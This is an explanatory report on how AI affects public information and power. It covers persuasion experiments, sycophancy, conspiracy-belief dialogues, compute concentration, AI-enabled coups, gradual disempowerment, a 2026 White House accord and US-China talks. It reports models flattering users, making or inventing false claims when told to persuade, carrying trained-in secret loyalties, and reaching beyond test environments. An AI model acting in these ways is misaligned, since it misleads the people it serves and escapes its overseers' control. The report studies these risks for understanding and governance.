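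Programs that detect AI text make mistakes, so the share of pages they flag can be misleading. Suppose a detector flags a share *f* of all pages, catches a share *s* of those with AI text, and wrongly flags a share *e* of the rest. The true share is then

p = (f − e) / (s − e)

If a detector flags 30% of pages as AI-written, and it catches 90% of AI pages but wrongly flags 10% of human ones, the true share of AI pages is 25%. Researchers can estimate the rate of wrong flags from pages captured before 2022, because hardly any of them can contain AI text. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction, with two detectors and separate error rates for different languages and kinds of site.

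The figure is weak evidence of how much of the web is false. A dog-walking business that uses AI to tidy up its home page misleads nobody, and sites like this account for much of the growth. Among the least connected sites, which are mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal pages, 27.5% of pages contained AI text. Among the few hundred sites with the most important links, the share was 11.6%. Visokay and colleagues also cite an audit of 186,000 articles that American newspapers published in summer 2025, which found AI text in roughly 9% of them, mostly in small local papers. People who read well-known sites therefore see less AI text than the overall figure suggests. But a small local paper may be the only one that reports on the town council, so its readers have little to compare it with.

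The trend in newly published text is less clear. According to Visokay and colleagues, the marketing firm Graphite found that AI's share of new English-language articles rose sharply, then stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026. AI's share of the whole web could still have risen during that time, because new pages were added to older ones that people wrote. But a level share of new articles wouldn't explain why that rise got faster, so AI text may be spreading more quickly in other languages or on pages that aren't articles.

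### Persuasion with or without the truth

Unlike a web page, a chatbot can answer each reader's objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with people who had good reason to be persuasive. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders shifted opinion on average, compared with a chat about a non-political topic, and how much further AI shifted it.

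| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations.

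In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, so false claims seem to have helped too.

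An earlier and larger set of experiments found that making AI more persuasive can make it less accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models argue with nearly 77,000 people about 707 political issues. The most persuasive of eight strategies was to tell the model to provide facts and evidence. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed that instruction, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average combination.

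The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A campaign therefore gains little by having its AI lie, but it also has little reason to spend effort preventing careless errors.

These effects fade. In a follow-up five to ten months after the 2026 experiments, AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared too. The participants were also paid for conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, which few voters would volunteer for. But many people already talk to chatbots every week, and nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase such a shift.

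### Answers that flatter the user

AI can also mislead people by flattering them or agreeing with them too readily, a tendency called sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

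The forum result overstates the flattery somewhat. Because Cheng and colleagues selected only posts with a guilty verdict, a model that made mistakes in both directions would also have looked too lenient. The comparison on general advice doesn't have this problem.

Cheng and colleagues then tested how AI flattery affects people. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with an AI that either flattered them or didn't. Those who talked to the flattering AI rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger, at 62% and 28%, when people read about an imaginary quarrel and a single AI reply. The flattering AI's answers were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

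People rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. This helps to explain why training on people's approval can produce flattery, and why developers who resist it may lose customers. The experiments measured people's stated intentions immediately after a conversation, so they don't show how many friendships suffered. They also compared a flattering AI with a more critical one, but didn't compare either with asking nobody.

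If both sides of a quarrel consult a flattering model, each may come away more certain of being right. The same could happen to two parties in a parliament or two governments in a border dispute. No experiment has tested this, but such an effect would weaken the part of wisdom that depends on people reaching agreement.

### Similar answers for everyone

When many people write about the same question and ask the same few AI models for help, their drafts may become more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), which examines papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, summarises several studies of this effect. In one, by Doshi and Hauser, ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another. In another, people who used a model to generate ideas came up with more similar ideas as a group, even though each felt more productive.

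Using AI models from different companies may not do much to keep people's writing varied. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes research in which people's writing became more similar in style even when their models came from different developers. This would make sense if the companies train on much of the same text and reward similar answers.

Similar opinions are a much bigger problem than similar style, but there is less evidence that AI produces them. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* also describes an analysis of 880,000 texts, which found that AI made the writing more uniform but left the main content unchanged. In an experiment described in *PersonaMail* (2026), however, people who wrote argumentative essays with an early OpenAI model used a narrower range of concepts as well as words.

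If opinions and factual claims do converge, readers will find it harder to check one source against another. Suppose a source is three times as likely to report a claim when it is true as when it is false. Starting from even odds, one report makes the claim 75% likely to be true, and three independent reports make it about 96% likely. If all three writers got the claim from the same model, the second and third reports add no evidence, and the probability stays at 75%. Readers can't tell from the bylines that the reports share a source.

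### Why the harm spreads beyond the people misled

Information pollution can hurt even people who never believe a false claim. Suppose careful news outlets are right 95% of the time and careless ones 55% of the time, and readers can't tell them apart. If careless outlets publish a tenth of all stories, a reader should give any story a 91% chance of being true. If their share grows to 60%, the chance falls to 71%. Sensible readers then trust the careful outlets much less, even though those outlets are as accurate as before.

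Outlets also have less reason to be careful when readers can't tell which of them check their facts. An outlet that does pays for the checking but gets no more trust than one that doesn't. If it stops checking, the average quality of reporting falls and readers trust all outlets even less. Economists describe a similar process in the market for used cars, where buyers who can't recognise a good car will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling.

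Experiments on persuasion support part of this argument. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up. Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. However, they were chatting with a stranger and had little chance to look anything up, whereas newspaper readers know the paper's name and record. If readers can still recognise a careful outlet, a large amount of bad content elsewhere may even make its reputation more valuable.

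There is less evidence that people respond to polluted information by trusting everything less. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI argue for or against conspiracy theories. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, and rose more when the AI had argued for the theory, often with false claims. People who don't notice they are being misled have no reason to become suspicious. General distrust would come later, if at all, once they found out they had been fooled and couldn't tell by whom.

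### Conversations that reduced false beliefs

AI's ability to produce evidence quickly can also help correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and explain what convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then responded to each person's evidence in a three-round conversation lasting about eight minutes. A control group talked with the AI about something else.

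After people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI, their belief in it fell by about 20%, and the effect was just as large two months later. Belief fell for theories about the 2020 US election and COVID-19, and even among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview. In the first of the two main experiments, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Many psychologists had thought that facts could do little to change such beliefs because people hold them to meet emotional needs.

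The AI was also accurate. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of its claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, reports that the method has since worked on antisemitic conspiracy theories.

In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton points out that most believers still believe after a fall of a fifth in belief. He thinks the needs behind the beliefs remain. The people who would benefit most may also be the least likely to start a conversation with a chatbot about their beliefs unless someone pays them to.

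### An AI that helps groups agree

AI may also help people who disagree find common ground. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* explains how it works. Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts several statements, for instance 32, that the group might accept. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system counts the predicted rankings as votes to choose a winner. Members criticise the winning statement, and the system repeats the process to produce a better one.

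Tessler and colleagues tested the AI mediator on 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided afterwards. The AI's first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion, and the statements it revised after the round of criticism gave minority views somewhat more weight than their share. The AI wrote a statement in seconds, while human mediators took several minutes, so it could serve far more groups.

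But a statement that everyone endorses isn't necessarily wise. A group could agree on something vague, or on a plan based on a shared factual mistake, and either would count as a success for the mediator. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes the scholar Volpe's argument that Habermas never thought discussion should aim at consensus, and that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with people's freedom to argue as they see fit.

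People may also refuse to take part in deliberations that AI helps to run. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join such a deliberation, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. But they were judging a description, and might have changed their minds after seeing what such a system can write.

### What decides whether AI helps or harms

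The same model can spread a false belief or correct it, depending on its instructions. In their 2026 experiments, Costello and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Nearly all the theories were false. An AI then argued for or against each person's theory. The table gives the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
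|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Without an instruction to be accurate, the AI was not consistently better at correcting false beliefs than at spreading them. With the instruction, it became much worse at spreading them and stayed about as good at correcting them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and in many of these it ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts.

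A developer can build this preference for truth into a model. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to promote a theory and allowed it to invent evidence, it usually argued against the theory instead, and belief in it fell by 14 points. The three other leading models in that experiment nearly always followed the instruction, and between 41% and 89% of their claims in favour of the theories were false.

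Safeguards at the leading companies would not apply to everyone. In the 2025 experiments on political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues had a small open-weight model write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, then used a second model to pick the one most likely to change the person's mind. This made the small model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had released the previous summer. A political group with a modest budget could do the same, using a model that no company could switch off.

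The method is very similar to the Habermas Machine's. Both systems generate many candidates and use a second model to choose among them, but this one picks the reply predicted to shift a person's view the most, while the Habermas Machine picks the statement predicted to be acceptable to a whole group. A chatbot trained on users' ratings learns to give answers that please individual users. The effect on public argument therefore depends heavily on whose approval developers train the model to win, and on whether accuracy counts in the score.

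Corrections can repair some of the damage. After the conversations that promoted a theory, Costello and colleagues had a second AI refute the false claims, and belief in the theory fell below where it had started. But the researchers had a record of every claim and delivered the correction within minutes, and people misled outside a study would seldom get one like it.

What people share may matter more than what they privately believe. In one of the 2026 experiments, participants wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they were to share it. The proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after an AI argued against it, and rose by at most 9 points, depending on the model, after an AI argued for it. People may be more careful about what they say in public, where being wrong can damage their reputation. However, the posts were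 hypothetical, and an organisation that wanted to spread a theory could use AI to write its own posts.

AI can also check facts on a scale that people can't. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI with web search to rate the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims, and its ratings on a sample correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Such ratings are reliable enough to detect that one chatbot is much less accurate than another, though many individual ratings will be wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research by Luettgau and others in which talking to an AI increased people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet did.

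Checking claims one by one doesn't catch every misleading argument. The GPT-4o model that had to be accurate still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, partly by choosing facts that suggested a false conclusion. For instance, an AI can accurately describe how governments experimented on their citizens without consent, and leave the reader to conclude that aircraft are spraying chemicals today. It is hard to write a rule against this because philosophers haven't settled when selecting facts this way becomes manipulation.

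People may also lack the time to check an AI's claims. If each claim took five minutes to check, a person would need about three hours to check the 37 claims in a typical 14-minute conversation with a persuasive AI. An AI fact-checker could do this almost instantly, but the reader would then have to trust whoever runs it, which might be the company that made the persuasive AI.

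## Consequential decisions in the hands of a few leaders

The companies that train the most capable AI models also decide what those models refuse to do, who may use them and when to release them. Few companies can afford to train such models, so a small number of executives make decisions that affect billions of people. If AI also replaces the staff, officials and soldiers whose cooperation leaders have always needed, leaders will be able to do more and fewer people will be able to stop or correct them.

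### Who owns the computing power

Training a leading model takes a huge number of specialised chips. The United Nations scientific panel reports that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. US institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private firms produced 91% of notable models.

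Such counts omit unreported clusters. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, a public database from a research organisation that tracks AI, covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's capacity in March 2025, though Epoch AI thinks the overall distribution is broadly representative. In the same database, private companies' share of capacity grew from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

Ownership of AI computing power is concentrated among companies as well as countries. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Their supply chain is even more concentrated. The UN panel lists three companies that each have at least 80% of the world market for their step: ASML for the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC for making the most advanced chips, and Nvidia for designing AI chips.

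These shares are an imperfect guide to who trains the most capable models. Most AI computing power probably goes to other uses, according to Epoch AI's estimate of how much the leading developers have. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, which have some influence over them because they can raise the price or refuse to renew. This is a partial check on the developers, but only a few other very large companies hold it, and some of them sell competing models.

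### What outsiders can't see

Developers set their own thresholds for how dangerous a model must be before they restrict it, and the UN panel notes that outsiders have no standard way to verify those thresholds. Outsiders also can't examine models they don't know about. When METR studied Anthropic's progress in October 2026, its estimate depended partly on unreleased models, and the company removed much of the most informative evidence before publication.

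The advantage this gives insiders grows with the pace of progress. Suppose a company uses each new model internally for six months before releasing it. If time horizons double every four months, insiders' models have a time horizon about 2.8 times as long as the public's. If AI research speeds up until horizons double every two months, the same delay makes it eight times as long. Regulators and journalists would then be judging the company by models much weaker than the ones its leaders were using. Releasing every model's parameters would remove the advantage, but spreading powerful models that widely is also dangerous.

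### Leaders who need fewer people

Presidents and chief executives need soldiers to follow orders, officials to run departments and engineers to keep systems working. Any of them can refuse, delay or tell a journalist. In August 1991, when hardliners in the Soviet leadership tried to seize power, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

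In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways. First, a leader could replace human staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. Second, someone inside an AI developer could train a secret loyalty into a model, which would behave normally until an army or ministry depended on it. That model might also pass the loyalty on to later models it helped train. Third, a small group could keep exclusive access to AI that was far better than people at hacking, political strategy and weapons design.

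A plot is more likely to stay secret if it needs fewer people. Suppose it needs 100, and each has an independent 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is about 0.6%. If AI does the work of all but five of them, that chance rises to 77%. Real plotters recruit people they trust, and those people influence one another, so a hundred helpers would protect the public less than this calculation suggests.

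AI systems could refuse too. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models not to help with coups, let outsiders check for secret loyalties, and give several institutions access to the most powerful systems. But copies of one model don't refuse independently. A false story that deceives one copy will probably deceive the others, and whoever controls the training can train all of them not to refuse.

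No one has yet staged a coup this way, and today's AI couldn't do most of the work. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed on nearly two thirds of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Replacing soldiers would also require machines that can hold a street or guard a building. Office work would be easier to automate. A government that wants to read every citizen's messages currently needs many analysts, some of whom may object. AI could do much of that reading well before it could command an army.

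### Institutions that stop needing citizens

People could also lose influence without anyone plotting to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments and economies serve people partly because they need people to function. Citizens openly influence governments by voting, and companies by choosing what to buy. Governments also need workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out policy, which gives even dictators a reason to educate people and keep them from revolting. Kulveit and colleagues think the influence people have from being needed may matter more than voting, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

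People get much of this influence from their work. Labour's share of US output has stayed at around 60% for more than a century. If AI did most of the work, governments would draw more of their revenue from AI profits and less from wages. If workers provide 60% of a government's revenue and half of them go on strike, the government loses 30% of its revenue. If workers provide only 6%, the same strike costs it 3%, and ministers can wait for the strikers to give up.

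Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", whose governments rely on income such as oil revenue. Because these governments depend less on taxpayers, citizens take less part in politics, and rulers can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Norway is an exception, since it has a great deal of oil and remains democratic. It was already a stable democracy when companies found the oil in 1969, which suggests that strong institutions can survive if they are in place before a government comes to depend less on taxpayers.

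The position of pensioners gives another reason for doubt. Most do little paid work and no fighting, yet democratic governments protect their incomes because they vote in large numbers. Votes can evidently preserve some influence after people lose their economic leverage. But pensioners live among working people who still have that leverage and expect to retire one day. If hardly anyone had economic leverage, citizens would depend much more on leaders choosing to respect election results.

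Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies can influence the governments expected to limit their use of AI, and the voters expected to limit those governments. They cite tobacco companies, which spent decades using their profits to shape both law and public opinion. Fixing the problem in one place can also create it in another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but the government supporting them no longer depends on them.

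Rivalry makes it hard to resist handing decisions to AI. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose customers to a faster competitor, and a country that does so may fear falling behind militarily. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They argue from incentives and historical comparison, and say little about timing. AI has so far had almost no effect on employment in the Danish data that the UN panel cites, so most people still have the leverage that comes from work.

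### Why one judge may do worse than eleven

A capable leader might not need to be restrained by others in order to decide well. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave a reason to doubt this in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them right, and each member independently has a chance *p* of choosing it. For an odd number *n* of members, the chance that the majority is right is

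P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs over every *k* greater than n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of *n*. If *p* is 0.6, one person is right 60% of the time, a majority of three 65% of the time, and a majority of eleven 75% of the time. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100%. This result is known as Condorcet's jury theorem.

As with voters who all follow one AI adviser, much of the benefit of a larger group disappears if its members make the same mistakes, perhaps because they all read the same briefing. If each member is wrong more often than right, a larger group does worse than a smaller one.

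| Eleven people vote | Each member is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Members judge independently | 60% | 75% |
| All follow one briefing half the time and judge independently otherwise | 60% | 68% |
| All always follow one briefing | 60% | 60% |
| Members judge independently but are misinformed | 40% | 25% |

So the theorem supports including more people in a decision only when they do better than chance and think for themselves. The public may do no better than chance on technical questions about AI, where a plausible error can spread widely. A company's leaders may not think independently, because they often share a profession, a city and a large financial stake in the same outcome.

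A single leader who follows the majority view of independent advisers gets nearly the same benefit as a committee. The number of people with formal authority therefore matters less than whether the leader has to listen. A president who needs the legislature's votes must take its objections seriously, while a founder who controls a company can ignore a warning from the safety team.

### Decisions that put other people at risk

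The theorem also assumes that everyone wants the same right answer. Suppose releasing a model would earn a company $20 billion, with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, mostly to people outside the company. The expected damage is $50 billion, so the release is bad for the world. But if the company is worth $1 trillion and can't lose more than that, its own expected loss is only $10 billion. Its leaders could estimate every number perfectly and still release the model. To prevent this, the people at risk would need some say in the decision, or courts and regulators would have to make the company bear more of the cost.

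### Dissent, ambition and rivalry

Large groups can also lose the benefit of dissent if their members keep quiet. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, opposed the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in written memos but said little in the decisive meetings, and later blamed himself for keeping quiet. The invasion failed within days. Still, when more people know of a plan, more of them have the chance to object. Secrecy about new AI models reduces that chance. AI advisers that flatter their users also reduce it, because a leader may mistake their agreement for a second opinion.

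The way people become leaders may also favour those who take large risks. Suppose there are 100 founders of technology companies. Fifty are cautious and double the value of their companies. The other fifty gamble, each with a one in five chance of growing their company tenfold and otherwise going bankrupt. Both strategies produce the same average growth, but the ten largest companies at the end all belong to gamblers. The success of those ten founders is poor evidence that they judge risks well. Failure would also have harmed mainly them and their investors, while a failure with very powerful AI could harm everyone.

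Some AI leaders are exceptions. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic largely because they worried about safety. But people who thought nobody should build such systems mostly didn't found AI companies, so their view is missing when executives make decisions. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, worries about the worst leaders as well as the typical ones, warning in The National that AI's growing power could do great harm if even some people use it carelessly or deliberately misuse it.

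Competition can give less cautious leaders more of the decisions even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose two AI companies start out the same size. One tests its models thoroughly and doubles in size each year, while the other tests less and grows 2.5-fold. After five years, the less careful company is about three times as large as its rival and has about 75% of their combined market. The cautious company's leaders may foresee this and cut their own testing, hoping to keep some influence over how the industry behaves.

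Larger groups of companies can race too, and twenty evenly matched companies might race harder than three. Rivalry is therefore an argument against leaving consequential decisions to competing leaders, however many there are. A monopoly would have no rival to race against, but everyone would depend on the judgment of one company.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of safety commitments the executives made at a White House meeting. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and the same day he ordered federal agencies to adopt it.

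Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that each company agreed to four layers of control over its most advanced models. First, the company must monitor what its models can do during training and use, including whether they could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks, and prevent them from breaking into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an external auditor assesses them again. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed. Three of the signatories, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had already disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond their test environments.

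The accord gives more people inside and around each company a chance to notice a mistake. But nobody outside a company can force it to act on what these people find. The law firm Baker Botts points out in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. The text leaves room to turn the commitments into law later.

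Each company also chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Financial auditing shows why that might matter. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, the year before Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. No such board inspects AI auditors, so a company could replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one.

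According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, officials and company representatives met on 3 December to discuss how to carry out the accord. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also aim for their board committees to have met by then to review compliance. Four months from signature to working controls would be quick compared with most legislation, but the companies would decide for themselves, at least at first, what counts as an adequate minimum.

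Promises between individuals are vulnerable when those individuals leave. Jensen Huang, who signed for Nvidia, had resigned as its head by mid-November. The company still sent representatives to the December meeting, so its commitment has survived his resignation so far.

A wider group may have some influence on what comes next. In October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the force's plan to work with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, as well as AI companies, and to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. These groups can offer the independent judgments that Condorcet's theorem relies on, but the president is free to ignore them.

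### The talks between the United States and China

China and the United States, which have 90% of the computing power in the UN panel's list, have also begun to talk about AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials first met in September as part of a round of trade negotiations. Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round was planned for November.

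In a November speech, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and China would be able to warn each other promptly of a serious incident. In Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he adds that he expects them to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in control of the technology. A treasury secretary and trade negotiators can speak for their governments, but people who study AI accidents or nuclear crises have different expertise and might ask different questions.

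An incident channel could directly add to wisdom by helping leaders find out what is happening before they respond. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who points out that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that it hadn't launched a deliberate attack. The scenario is plausible, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running in a security test. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 after slow communication had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous.

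The channel's usefulness will depend on details that the governments had not made public before Trump and Xi's planned meeting on 18 and 19 November. The investor Stephen Wu asked who would answer at each end and whether the text defined an "incident", which could mean a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The talks also leave out most of the world. If the United States and China agreed on how much risk to accept from a new model, people in Brazil or Nigeria would bear part of that risk without having a say.

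### Whether a few leaders could agree on restraint

Talks like these are possible partly because few parties have to take part. Suppose each party has an independent 90% chance of accepting a limit on dangerous research. Two governments would both accept 81% of the time, six companies would all accept 53% of the time, and fifty companies would all accept only about 0.5% of the time. Fewer parties are also easier to monitor, and a limit that bound the United States and China would cover most of the computing power needed to train frontier models.

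This is the best argument for leaving decisions to a few leaders, and it is a strong one if the main danger is a race. But a small group's agreements aren't more likely to serve other people just because they are easier to reach, since the leaders can also agree to protect themselves. For example, large AI companies might support safety rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for such an anti-competitive "moat".

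A single expert can also be more reliable than a group of less expert people. If eleven people are each right 55% of the time, their majority decision is right 63% of the time, so one expert who is right 70% of the time does better. An experienced researcher may well have that kind of advantage over the public in judging whether a training method is safe. But a majority of eleven independent experts, each as good as the first, would be right 92% of the time. Valuing expertise is therefore usually a reason to consult experts outside the company rather than rely on the one who runs it. Executives' technical knowledge also gives them no special insight into how much risk other people should have to accept.

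### Who can still say no

AI leaders still answer to many people they can't simply replace. Investors can withhold money, and courts can order damages. Voters can remove the politicians who protect a company, though only at elections. The European Commission can demand information from developers and fine them. Some companies have also voluntarily paused work after safety incidents.

In the United States, Ferguson's agency has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies, and Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. This goes well beyond anything in the accord. But Ferguson is also a vice chair of the president's task force on AI, so an official investigating the companies also helps shape the administration's policy towards them.

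A company's board is a weaker check when one person controls the shareholder votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace its directors, including those on the committee that the accord requires. An independent committee could still embarrass him by resigning or publishing its concerns, which may be enough to stop a reckless decision he doesn't care much about.

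Staff and investors can overrule a board even when it acts, as happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. People still dispute whether the employees were right, but OpenAI couldn't have carried on without them. Staff would lose this leverage at a company whose AI did most of the research, because the company could let them leave.

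## Destructive capability in the hands of many

When each person can do serious damage alone, safety depends on the least careful person able to act, so a group can be wise on average and still be unsafe. If a thousand laboratories held a dangerous virus and 999 handled it perfectly, the other one could still start an epidemic. Giving more people a share in decisions would avoid some of the dangers of leaving those decisions to a few leaders, but it would not remove this risk.

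### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that even unselfish people with no bias towards action will do harmful things too often if each can act without the others' consent. This happens because the person who goes ahead is usually the one who has most overestimated the benefits.

In their model, an act has a true value *V* to the world, which nobody knows. Each of *N* people estimates it independently, with errors that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each goes ahead if the act looks beneficial. If the act is really harmful, the chance that somebody does it anyway is

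P = 1 − F(−V)^N

where F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x. Suppose the act is harmful by one standard deviation, so *V* is −1. One person refrains 84% of the time. Five people all refrain only 42% of the time, and twenty only 3% of the time. The chance that someone acts is therefore about 16% with one person, 58% with five and 97% with twenty.

| People able to act | Harmful by 1 standard deviation | By 2 | By 3 |
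|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% | 3% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 74% |

A few well-meaning people will rarely do anything as bad as the acts in the last column, but in a group of a thousand, at least one probably will. When anyone can act alone, the most optimistic opinion determines whether the act happens, and that opinion gets further from the truth as the group grows. Condorcet's jury theorem describes the opposite effect for majority votes, which become more accurate in larger groups because they follow the middle opinion.

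Real people share some of their mistakes, which weakens the effect. If half of the variation in the errors were shared by everyone, the chance that at least one of twenty people acts would fall from 97% to about 65%, which is still four times the risk with one person.

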